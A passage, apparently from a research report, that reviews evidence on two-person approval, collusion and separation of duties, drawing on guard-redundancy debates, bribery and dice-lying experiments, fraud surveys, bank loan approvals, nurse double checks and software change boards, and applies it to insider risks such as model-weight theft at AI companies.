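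The third concern is that people take more risks when they feel protected. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Managers who had been leaning towards a delay changed their minds when an official reminded them that the second ring was there as a backup. Other researchers explain the decision differently. Diane Vaughan, for example, blames a culture that had slowly come to treat risky launches as normal. But the backup clearly featured in the managers' reasoning, and an engineer who submits a riskier change because "the safety team will catch it" reasons the same way.

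Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, replied that Sagan had shown what could happen without showing how often it does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, noted that the result depends heavily on an assumption about shirking. Sagan started with a guard who is 75 percent effective and let each new guard take 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard would reduce the others' effectiveness by a percentage of what remained. If the group succeeds whenever at least one guard does, these assumptions give very different results:

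| Guards | Minus 15 percentage points each time | Minus 15 percent each time | Minus 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn said no public data showed which column is closest to the truth. For approvals, though, the most important step is adding a second person, and that helps in every column. The columns first differ on the effect of adding a third.

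Bunn also pointed out that a very small group cannot run a two-person rule. Adding people can allow a group to ensure that nobody is alone at a critical point, as handlers of nuclear weapons do (Russian guards work in threes). But he warned against hiring in a hurry, since rushed background checks make it more likely that one of the new guards is an attacker.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modeled Sagan's three concerns in a computer simulation. Infiltration by corrupt guards made security fall as the site hired more people. Shirking alone wasted effort without causing a lasting fall in security, though it made infiltration more damaging. The result for shirking depends partly on the model's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55 percent, so enough hiring must eventually help. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, finds that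 relying on others can by itself make a larger group less reliable.

The simulation's most useful result for a company is that hiring more guards helped once the capacity to supervise them grew with their number. An AI company that doubles its approvers without adding anyone to check their work repeats the mistake that made the simulated site less secure.

### Random approvers, rotation and later audits

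Most proposed remedies try to stop two people from knowing in advance that they will handle the same request. Nash and Poland describe an early commercial example, a hand-held device called the RGL250 that banks used to authenticate payment instructions. It recognised up to 12 authorising officers, divided into a Green team and a Yellow team. Each day a manager activated one or two officers from each team, and every payment needed approval from one Green and one Yellow officer.

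Suppose two teams each have six officers, one of whom is corrupt, and the manager picks one officer from each team at random every day. The two corrupt officers will be on duty together one day in 36, on average. If the manager picks two from each team, they will be on duty together one day in nine. Even at one day in 36, colluders who wait have a 46 percent chance of sharing at least one shift in a month of 22 working days. Rotation works well against a fraud that needs the same pair every week, such as false invoices from one supplier, and less well against copying weights, which they need to do only once. It also fails if the manager who draws up the rota is part of the scheme.

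A company can go further and have software pick the approver at random after the engineer has submitted her request. If she has one friend among 20 approvers, she has a 5 percent chance of getting him. But if she can withdraw the request and submit it again, 20 attempts give her the same 64 percent chance as before. The software should therefore send a resubmitted request to the same approver, and record every withdrawal. Random choice also lowers the quality of review, because approvers from distant teams know less about the work.

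Auditing approvals afterward makes it riskier for approvers to pass requests without reading them. If an auditor checks a random 10 percent of approvals, an employee who gets 30 bad requests approved has about a 96 percent chance of having at least one of them examined. The company could also measure how carefully approvers read by planting harmless but clearly wrong requests among the real ones and counting how many pass. If approvers pass ten out of 200, they are failing to read about 5 percent of requests, though they may read more carefully once they know about the test. Bunn recommended a similar test for nuclear guards, using mock attacks to find out how group size affects performance.

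Audits are much weaker against an act that needs to succeed only once. A 10 percent sample has a 10 percent chance of including the single request that let a thief copy the weights, and by the time the auditor reads it, the copy may be out of the company's reach. The threat of being caught later may deter an employee who plans to stay in her job, but it will do little to stop one who plans to flee.

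## Laboratory experiments on joint decisions and second checks

In several economics experiments where students played for small sums and could talk to each other, adding people to a decision made corruption more common. If two people decide independently, a corrupt deal that needs both of them should be much rarer than one that needs a single person, and corruption did fall in some experiments where the students couldn't talk. It also fell in one where a monitor could report them. There are far fewer experiments on honest mistakes, and their results are mixed.

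### A bribery game with one official or two

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich. (The "four-eyes principle" is the usual name for two-person approval in research on corruption.) One player is a briber, such as a firm that wants a favour, and another is an official. The instructions never mention bribery. Each player starts a round with 12 units, worth 5 euro cents each, and the round has three steps:

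1. The briber sends the official between 0 and 12 units. The experimenter triples the amount, because money is assumed to matter more to a poor official than to a rich firm.
2. The official accepts or rejects the money. If she rejects it, she keeps only the original amount and the rest goes to the public.
3. If she accepts, she decides whether to do the favour. It earns the briber 16 units, costs her 4 and costs the public 24.

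"The public" was four other participants picked at random or, in some sessions, a donation to Doctors without Borders. If the briber sends 5 units, the players end the round with these amounts:

| The official's choice | Briber | Official | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the money | 7 | 17 | +10 |
| Accepts and does the favour | 23 | 23 | −24 |
| Accepts and does nothing | 7 | 27 | −4 |

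A purely selfish official would take the money and do nothing, and a briber who expected that would send nothing. But the same players play ten rounds together, and an official who cheats the briber can expect fewer bribes later. A corrupt deal therefore depends on trust between the two people, because neither can enforce it in court.

Schikora then replaced the single official with two, who first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the deal failed, so either official could veto it. In one version, each official received the full tripled bribe and so had the same incentives as an official acting alone. In another, they split the bribe and the cost of the favour.

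Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official, 47 percent with two officials who each got the full bribe, and 42 percent with two who split it. If two officials had each independently been willing 25 percent of the time, both would have agreed only about 6 percent of the time.

Schikora explains the result by how the pairs argued. When each official got the full bribe, the two initially disagreed about the favour in 32 percent of cases. The reluctant official could have stopped the deal by holding out, but 73 percent of these disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, compared with 53 percent when the officials split the bribe. Schikora sorted the officials' messages into 132 statements, of which only 12 percent mentioned the harm to others, while 56 percent were about strategy, for example that doing the favour now would bring another bribe next round.

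Pairs also gave bribers a stronger incentive to offer large bribes, and bribers responded by offering more. Schikora estimates that a single official did the favour for 20 percent of 3-unit bribes and 56 percent of 8-unit bribes, while a pair who split the money did it for 15 percent and 70 percent.

This design makes collusion unusually easy because the briber's money reaches both officials automatically, so neither has to find out whether the other is corrupt. But a corrupt engineer at an AI company would have to suggest colluding to an approver who might report her. The experiment had only 16 pairs of officials in one version and 12 in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

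### Bigger groups, silent partners and monitors

Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, also found that groups offered and accepted bribes more readily than individuals in both Germany and China. Their dataset, Li, Bühren and Frank's *Converted data* (2015), covers 504 students at the University of Kassel and Nankai University. Groups of three played the briber and the official, and the members could talk but had to agree on a decision.

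German women were the exception, since they were less corrupt in groups than alone. The most corrupt groups were all-male in Germany but mixed in China, so a group's gender mix is a poor basis for choosing a company's approvers. The experiment also put groups on both sides of the deal at once, so it tests the effect of adding an approver less directly than Schikora's does.

Anja Bodenschatz and Bernd Irlenbusch put the second person on the briber's side only. Both bribers had to decide to pay, and they could not talk to each other. Adding the second briber reduced bribes when the game was repeated but made no difference when it was played only once. The one-time result does not fit the simple theory, which predicts a fall in both cases. Perhaps each briber felt less responsible because the other could have refused.

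Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, suspected that talking explained why these experiments disagreed. In her game at the University of Passau, a firm could offer a bribe to two officials. If both accepted, the firm's payoff rose from €6 to €12 and each official's from €2 to €4. Only some pairs of officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

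| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Each official accepts | 50% | 52% |
| Both would accept if they decided independently | 25% | 27% |
| Both actually accept | 25% | 41% |
| Both make the same choice | 50% | 79% |

In Horten's experiment, talking hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two much more likely to choose the same thing. Officials who could not talk behaved exactly like the independent approvers in the theory. The evidence is weak, however. It comes from a student's seminar paper, and the 177 participants received snacks instead of the euros shown on their screens. The experimenter represented the harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. Each participant played five rounds, so the 178 bribes they considered were not independent tests.

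Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring two people reduced corruption by making the outcome of a bribe less certain. But the whole benefit disappeared when the briber worked through an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. At an AI company, a colleague who knows which approvers never ask questions could weaken a two-person requirement in a similar way. Choosing approvers at random would make that knowledge less useful.

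In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* (2015), the economist Johann Graf Lambsdorff accepts that a second signature guards against one person's mistakes but argues that it does not reduce corruption. He argues that two people who decide together develop sympathy for each other, and each can excuse a wrong decision because the other did not object. He adds that controls based on distrust can weaken honest employees' motivation. His argument fits the Munich results well but is too sweeping given the later experiments, in which a second person sometimes helped.

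A monitor who might expose a corrupt deal has a clearer effect than a partner who might join it. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a monitor was present, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. This supports having someone outside the approval process check approvals and report what they find.

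### Pairs who lie about dice

Other experiments study lying instead of bribery. The best-known is Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration* (2015). Player A rolls a die in private and reports a number. Player B sees that number, rolls her own die in private and reports a number. If the two reports match, each player earns that number in euros, so two sixes pay €6 to each. Otherwise neither earns anything. Each pair plays 20 rounds, and the computer picks one of them to pay out.

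Honest pairs would match in one round out of six. Weisel and Shalvi compared this rate with the reports of 20 pairs in each of several versions of the experiment, and with the reports of 36 people who rolled and reported both dice alone.

| Version | Rounds with a reported match |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 17% |
| Both players earn the matching number | 82% |
| One person plays both parts | 55% |
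| B earns €6 for any match | 77% |
| B earns €1 for any match | 61% |
| B earns €1 whatever she reports | 42% |

Pairs who shared the gain lied more than people working alone. When B had nothing to gain, false matches fell sharply, although many Bs still lied to help a stranger. Changing A's pay in the same ways had almost the same effect, even though only B could complete a match.

An obvious lie by A also seemed to encourage B to lie. In five of the 20 pairs who shared the gain, A reported a six in every round, and all five partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 Bs reported a match in every round. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that people treat a partner's blatant lie as an invitation, and that helping a partner feels moral enough to offset some of the guilt.

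An approver on a fixed salary is closest to the last row of the table. A bonus for launching on time would move her closer to the second row, because she would then gain when a doubtful request goes through.

Weisel and Shalvi repeated the two most important versions of the experiment in Britain and got similar results. Doubling the payoffs there made no clear difference. There was weak evidence that adding £2 to every payoff, including in rounds without a match, reduced lying among pairs who shared the gain. There have been several allegations of data fraud in this field, so independent replications matter. According to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues replicated the shared-gain version and found a similar but smaller effect. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* reports frequent joint lying in a version with coins.

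### When pairs lie more

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. They found that groups lied more when:

- the financial incentives were higher
- the lie did not harm a third party
- the experiment took place in a laboratory rather than in the field
- the group had more men or younger members.

People also lied more when their partners did, and lying increased as a task went on. These findings are a reason to worry about fixed pairs of approvers, who have more time to learn what each other will tolerate. The finding on incentives differs from the British result on doubled payoffs. The larger dataset is probably the better guide, since doubling a payoff of a few pounds is a weak test.

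The meta-analysis is less informative about approvals than its size suggests, because it covers only tasks in which nobody punishes lying. Also, 78 percent of its 87,771 decisions come from the paired die game and its variations, in which B makes a second report rather than checking the first.

Two of the 21 tasks are more like an approval. In one, the second player sees the die that the first player rolled and must report the same roll. In the other, the first player says whether she rolled a target number and can offer the second player money before he checks her claim. They earn something only if he approves it. This closely resembles an engineer bribing her approver, but the two tasks together account for only 1.3 percent of the decisions.

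Drawing on this research, Margarita Leib suggests that managers act on small lies before they spread and forgive people who report wrongdoing they took part in. She also suggests emphasising who is harmed. An approval form could do this by naming the users a change will affect.

Careless checking may bring social rewards too. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) assigned each participant a leader who could check whether the participant had reported honestly on a task. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, this advantage appeared when cheating benefited both the participant and the leader, but not when it came at the leader's expense. An approver who signs without reading may therefore be popular with the engineers whose work she approves, so the company can't count on them to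 complain about her.

*Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that an honesty oath reduced lying, whereas a commitment to another person made no difference. It might help for a company to ask approvers to sign a statement that they have opened the test results. This would be easy to try, though people who sign the same statement 30 times a week may soon stop noticing it.

### Do two people catch more mistakes?

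The experiments on corruption reveal little about errors, because a bribed approver knows that a request is bad and a careless one doesn't. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied errors in 2000 by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight. An automated aid sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction that the other instruments contradicted. The crews were as likely as the solo participants to miss the problem or follow the wrong instruction. Warning participants about over-reliance on automation made them less likely to follow wrong instructions but didn't reduce the number of problems they missed. Both crew members had the same aid, so neither was well placed to correct the other. An approver who relies on the same dashboard as the testers is in a similar position.

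A small randomised trial with nurses was more encouraging. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, using either a single check or a double check of the medicines. They planted a wrong vial and a wrong dose. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with about half of the single-checking pairs. About a third of the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong dose, compared with about a tenth of the single-checking pairs.

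The double check helped with both errors, but most pairs still missed the dose error. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but to spot a wrong dose she has to calculate the right one from the patient's weight. If that explains the difference, an approver will be better at noticing that an engineer submitted the wrong file than that a safety test measured the wrong thing. The percentages are rough because the experiment had so few pairs.

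### How closely the experiments resemble an approval request

The experiments differ from each other, and from work at an AI company, in how tempting and how easy it is to collude.

| | Munich bribery game | Passau bribery game | Paired die game | Approval at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do both people gain? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main version | Only with a bribe or a shared goal |
| Can they talk? | Yes, if they keep disagreeing | In one of two versions | No, but B sees A's report | Yes |
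| Do they know each other? | No, but they play ten rounds together | No, and partners change every round | No, but they play 20 rounds together | Often |
| Can anyone catch them? | No | Yes, with a 0.3 percent chance per deal | No | Yes, through logs and audits |

Two engineers on the same team who face the same deadline resemble the Munich officials because they can talk, they will work together again, and they both benefit if the request goes through. An approver is more like the silent officials in Passau if she is on another team, has no stake in the launch, and doesn't know in advance which requests she will get. She is still easier to persuade than they were, because the engineer can call her.

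Laboratory experiments are a reasonable guide to small compromises, such as approving a launch before the last test has finished, but a poor guide to theft of model weights. In the Munich experiment, a corrupt favour cost the public 24 units, or €1.20, and an official who gave in risked nothing outside the game. An approver who helped a thief could lose her career and go to prison, but she might also be offered millions. Nobody has run an experiment with stakes like that, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

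Student samples probably exaggerate everyday dishonesty, since Leib and colleagues found more lying among younger people and in laboratories. AI companies also screen their staff, while experimenters don't screen their participants. But the experiments leave out foreign intelligence agencies, which could pick out the most vulnerable employees and spend months recruiting them.

Another limitation is that these games measure temptations that a large share of people give in to, while a company guarding against the theft of model weights is worried about perhaps one employee in a thousand. An experimenter would need about 20,000 participants, nearly twice as many as in the whole meta-analysis, to show reliably that a second person cuts the rate from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent.

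Companies could learn more about ordinary mistakes by randomly assigning each planted request in the test to a teammate or to an approver on another team, and seeing which group caught more.

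## Field data on fraud, hospital checks and software approvals

The strongest field evidence for a second approver comes from a European bank, where approval by a separate risk department cut mortgage defaults by more than half. In hospitals, however, nurses who have to check each other's work rarely do so independently, and outside approval boards slow software teams down without clearly making failures rarer. There is plenty of data on fraud, but most of it describes frauds that happened, so it cannot show how many frauds a control prevented.

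### What 2,402 fraud cases can show

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds people commit against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Each investigator described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud went undetected for a year.

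The investigators also named the main weakness behind each fraud. They attributed 33 percent of cases to missing controls, 19 percent to someone overriding an existing control and 18 percent to a lack of management review. They blamed a lack of independent checks or audits for only 4 percent, but these categories overlap. If a company lets one clerk both enter and pay invoices, one investigator might call that a missing control and another a lack of independent checks. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many frauds separation of duties would have stopped.

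| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two people together | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more together | 31% | $324,000 |
| Main culprit an employee | 41% | $50,000 |
| Main culprit a manager | 41% | $125,000 |
| Main culprit an owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 |

Executives' frauds had a median loss more than nine times that of ordinary employees' frauds and lasted almost three times as long (23 months against 8). Investigators named override of controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every rank, so executives' greater power to set controls aside may not explain the difference. The larger losses may instead reflect executives' access to more money.

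Groups of two or more people committed 49 percent of the frauds. Separation of duties relies on conspiracies being much rarer than solo misconduct, and this figure doesn't show otherwise, because a control that stops people acting alone will leave mostly conspiracies for investigators to find. Suppose 1,000 companies don't separate duties and have 50 frauds a year, 40 by one person and 10 by groups. Another 1,000 similar companies do separate duties, which stops 36 of the solo frauds and none of the group frauds. They have 14 frauds, and 10 of those, or 71 percent, involve collusion. The control has prevented nearly three-quarters of all fraud, but someone who studied only the remaining 14 cases could think it was ineffective because most of them involved collusion.

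ACFE's sample contains only organisations that suffered a fraud, so it can't be used to work out what share of organisations, with or without a particular control, suffer one in a given year. Although 29% of respondents had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, each described only their largest, which skews the sample towards big frauds and so probably towards collusion. Only 15 of the cases came from research and development departments, so the sample is a poor guide to theft of model weights.

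ACFE compares losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, but separation of duties is not one of them. The closest are management review and job rotation or mandatory leave, which temporarily puts someone else in an employee's job. A code of conduct is a useful comparison.

| Control | Organisations that had it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Duration with it | Duration without it |
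|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 | $186,000 | 10 months | 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | 27% | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 months | 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 months | 18 months |

Well-run organisations tend to have codes of conduct and also catch frauds sooner, which is a more likely explanation for the halved loss per fraud than the codes themselves. The same could explain some or all of the difference for management review. Job rotation more plausibly reduces losses itself, because many frauds need regular concealment and a stand-in may notice what the usual employee was hiding. The comparison covers only frauds that happened, so it can be evidence that a control makes frauds smaller or shorter, but not that it makes them rarer.

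ACFE also found that 12 percent of fraudsters had been controlling or unwilling to share their duties, and that frauds by such people lasted a median of at least 18 months. A company might therefore look more closely at an engineer who insists on handling every release herself, but it would first need to know how many honest engineers do the same.

### Weak controls and later fraud at listed companies

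Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with companies where nobody has discovered a fraud yet. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes this possible in the US by requiring auditors to give a yearly opinion on larger listed companies' financial controls. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) used these opinions to test whether weak controls precede accounting fraud by top managers.

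In a 2015 working version of their paper, Donelson and colleagues examine 14,093 auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007, each on one company in one year. In 1,488 of them, the auditor reported at least one "material weakness", a serious flaw in the company's controls. The researchers looked for accounting frauds revealed within three years of each opinion, counting settled shareholder lawsuits and government enforcement actions. They also paired 1,406 of the opinions that reported a weakness with opinions on similar companies with no reported weakness.

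Fraud came to light after 35 of the opinions that reported a weakness (2.49 percent) and 13 of the others (0.92 percent). Companies with weak controls were therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have a fraud revealed, though nearly all of them had none revealed.

In the study, weak controls predicted fraud even though 115 of the 127 fraud cases involved the chief executive or the chief financial officer, the people best placed to override controls. Sceptics had doubted that controls matter against people at the top. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, argued in 2006 that controls have little or no effect against collusion, which he saw in almost every significant fraud of this kind. According to the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), auditors had warned of a weakness before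 only 36 of the 127 frauds.

Donelson and colleagues also separated company-wide weaknesses, such as an inadequate internal audit department or poorly trained accounting staff, from weaknesses in a single account or process. Only the company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud. Of 27 frauds already under way when an auditor reported a weakness, only five were in an area the auditor had flagged.

The study by Donelson and colleagues does not isolate separation of duties. KPMG's *Internal controls over financial reporting part 1* gives an example of how a company discloses poor separation of duties, in which the company admits that it "has not appropriately restricted access to the accounting applications". Donelson and colleagues do not include this among their eight types of company-wide weakness, so a company with no other weakness would have fallen into the group that did not predict fraud.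 That result is not much evidence against separation of duties, because the group also contained every other narrow weakness and there were few frauds to count. But it fits the worry that dividing jobs within one department does little about executives who have power over the whole company.

Whether weak controls cause fraud is less clear. Weak controls predicted frauds that were already going on but not frauds that began later. Donelson and colleagues conclude that weak controls gave managers an opportunity, because if they were merely a sign of bad management, they should have predicted later frauds too. But an executive who is already falsifying the accounts also has a reason to keep the internal auditors weak, and the study cannot fully separate the two explanations. It does provide fairly good evidence against another explanation, that the auditors' reports simply prompted more investigations.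 Only three of the 36 legal complaints mentioned the reported weakness, and excluding them did not change the result.

### A bank that added a second approver

Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied a setting much closer to an experiment. At a large European bank, loan officers could approve ordinary mortgages alone, but riskier ones also needed approval from a risk manager in another department. Loan officers had incentives to make more loans. Risk managers earned a fixed salary, and colleagues blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted.

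The risk managers saw the riskier mortgages, so simply comparing those with the others would be misleading. Berg therefore used about 75,000 applications to compare loans on either side of the bank's cutoff for requiring a second approval. The bank moved that cutoff in May 2009, so Berg could also compare the same kinds of loan before and after the change. The risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half.

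In the 2014 working version, Berg gives an example from before the cutoff for a second approval moved, when only loans for more than the home's value needed one. Among borrowers with fairly good credit ratings, 5.26 percent of loans just below that cutoff defaulted within two years, compared with 1.77 percent of loans above it, even though the loans above it looked riskier on paper.

A loan officer could try to avoid the risk manager by adjusting the figures he entered. Berg checked for this by using the first figures each officer had entered, and still found a large effect. An AI company has the same problem if its engineers decide which of their changes count as minor. It could record how they first classified each change and look at those later reclassified as minor.

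The risk managers approved about 80 percent of the applications they saw. Rejecting the other 20 percent is enough to halve the default rate if they choose well. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 applicants would default. If the risk managers reject 200 applications, including 30 of those 50, then 20 bad loans remain among 800, and the default rate falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. One risk manager turned down a couple buying an old house because nobody had budgeted for the repairs it clearly needed.

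The risk managers may also have discouraged loan officers from submitting weak applications. In slides from the same year, Berg compares the risk managers to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The Church rarely rejected a candidate, because having a devil's advocate was enough to keep the other side honest.

Berg's study is good evidence for giving approval to a team with different incentives. The effect did not depend on the loan officer's experience, so the risk managers probably weren't just catching beginners' mistakes. The result also fits the dice experiments, in which people lied less when they had nothing to gain from a match. But Berg measured bad loans rather than fraud. The study also compares a second approver with none, so it doesn't show how well another loan officer would have done the job. The risk manager usually decided within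 one or two days, so the delay was modest.

### How nurses check each other's medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse verifies the drug and dose without help from the first. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the expected dose.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

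The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of them, or 1 percent. They made a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 6.5 percent. A manager who counted both independent and primed checks would have put compliance at 93.5 percent.

These required checks made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The result applies almost entirely to primed checks, which are not independent, as the simple arithmetic of two-person approval assumes they are. Only 36 checks were independent, too few for Westbrook and colleagues to tell whether independent checks work better.

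Double checks did seem to help when they were optional. Nurses chose to double-check 26 percent of the doses that didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower when they did. Perhaps nurses ask for an optional check because they have a doubt, but mainly want the signature when a check is required. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general.

Earlier research is no more conclusive. Koyama and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated only three as good. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. One of the good studies, at a Finnish hospital, covered 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were 56 percent lower with a double check. Another was the simulation with 43 pairs of nurses. Its percentages are less convincing than they look because the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin regardless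 of the rules.

Some of the other trials had worse flaws. In an American trial of insulin injections, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the comparison group. People miss or leave out many of their own errors, so this biased the results in favour of double-checking. Even so, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

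The review describes a small British children's hospital where observers recorded which steps of the double check nurses carried out. Nurses followed the rules at least 90 percent of the time for 11 of the 15 steps, but only 30 percent of the time for calculating the dose, which is probably the step that takes the most thought. An approver at an AI company who confirms the model's name, version and release date but never opens the test results is skipping a similar step.

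*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* reviews why nurses skip checks and lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Koyama and colleagues add that a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. More training would do little about most of these causes. A hospital or an AI company would have to give the second person time to check and make it safe for them to disagree.

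That time is expensive. In the study by Westbrook and colleagues, each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, which comes to 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. An Australian trial from 1992 found 2.12 errors per 1,000 double-checked doses and 2.98 per 1,000 single-checked ones. If both sets of figures applied to the same hospital, preventing one error would take:

1,000 ÷ (2.98 − 2.12) × 6.4 minutes ≈ 124 hours

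This is a lot of nursing time, especially since only about 1 to 4 percent of such errors harm a patient. The 124-hour estimate is very rough, because the 1992 trial covered drugs that nurses give by mouth, by inhaler or on the skin, and it probably missed many errors. But the time would be well worth spending if the error were a fatal dose or the release of a dangerous model.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices makes a similar case in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It agrees that there are few good studies, but argues that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously, which in practice would mean making fewer checks and doing them properly. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation were more likely to report frequent errors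 than units that double-checked everything, which seems to count against checking selectively. But units with no double checks did not report significantly more errors than units that checked everything, so the checks themselves don't easily explain the pattern. The units may have differed mainly in how willing they were to report errors.

### Approval boards and software failures

Many software companies require a change advisory board, a group from outside the team, to approve changes before they go live. DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, thinks this is usually a mistake. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* bases its advice on a 2019 report, which found that approval by a board or a senior manager made teams slower. The report found no evidence that more formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

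Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Forsgren, Humble and Kim's book *Accelerate* reports that teams that needed outside approval released software less often and took longer to restore service after a failure, but the share of their changes that failed was no different. It concludes that outside approval is worse than having no approval process.

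The most likely reason is that slow approval leads to bigger releases. Suppose a team finishes one small change each day but the approval board meets only on Fridays. The team will release five changes together, and if something breaks, engineers will have five possible causes to investigate instead of one. DORA reports that its data support a link between slow approval, larger releases and more failures.

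However, DORA's findings come from surveys in which people describe their own organisations, and nobody assigned the approval boards at random. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after trouble with unstable systems. A company with old, fragile software may therefore have both a board and frequent failures without the board having caused any of them. This evidence is too weak to support the claim that outside approval is worse than no approval at all.

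*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the UK regulator the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), analyses companies' records of more than a million software and other technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. About 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes.

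Some of the FCA's other findings support DORA. Firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer problems. But firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for over a year did better than firms with newer ones. Firms that made more use of DevOps, in which the same people often write and run the software, had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small for the FCA to draw a firm conclusion from this result. The FCA also warned that peer review and manual testing are prone to human error.

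The boards may have been useful despite their high approval rates. The bank's risk managers approved 80 percent of loans and still cut defaults by half. The boards also reviewed the riskiest changes, which would be likely to fail more often anyway. But if a board never rejects anything, engineers will eventually stop worrying about its review. The FCA suspected that many boards worked more like "flight control", coordinating changes rather than judging them.

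A software company could use Berg's method to test whether outside approval reduces failures. It would give each change a risk score, require outside approval above a fixed score, and compare failures among changes just above and just below that score.

### Whether peer review satisfies the rules

Companies also keep approval boards because of regulation. DORA describes a common requirement that someone other than the author approve each change, so that no individual controls the whole process. Compliance managers have to show auditors that this happened, and an outside board gives them a formal record of it.

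DORA replies that peer review can meet the same requirement if the development platform records each approval and blocks unapproved code. Automated tests then check for faults before release, and monitoring checks for them afterwards. For an auditor, the platform's records could be better evidence than a board's minutes, because the platform applies the rule to every change and logs who approved it.

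This reply works if the rule only requires a second person, but not under the Frontier Model Forum's version, which says that no single team should be able to carry out an operation with broad impact. The colleague who reviews a change may be on the author's team. DORA's research measures failed changes, most of which are presumably honest mistakes, so its findings are a good reason not to rely on boards to catch errors but are not evidence about fraud. If two engineers agreed to hide a back door in a model's safety filter, the change could work exactly as they intended and never count as a failure.

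A company can use peer review for most changes and require approval from outside the team for a few. DORA advises against sending every change through the same process, and recommends identifying high-risk changes early so that they get more scrutiny. In the FCA data, major changes made up less than 7 percent of the total. If an AI company had a similar mix and required another team's approval only for its major changes, more than nine in ten changes would move as fast as before.

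The other team should also review each change as soon as it is ready, because much of the harm DORA describes comes from waiting and bundling changes together. A delay of a day or two, like the one at the bank, would be a serious problem for an engineer repairing a live service, though it would hardly matter for a model that has already spent weeks in testing. DORA recommends making the ordinary approval process fast enough for emergencies too, which would give engineers fewer reasons to override it.

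## Case reports from banks and AI companies

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after a trader in Singapore lost £827 million and hid the losses in records he controlled. In 2008 a trader at the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion, although the bank employed separate staff to check his trades. The known insider cases at AI companies have cost far less, and the companies have disclosed much less about them.

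### Barings and its missing back office

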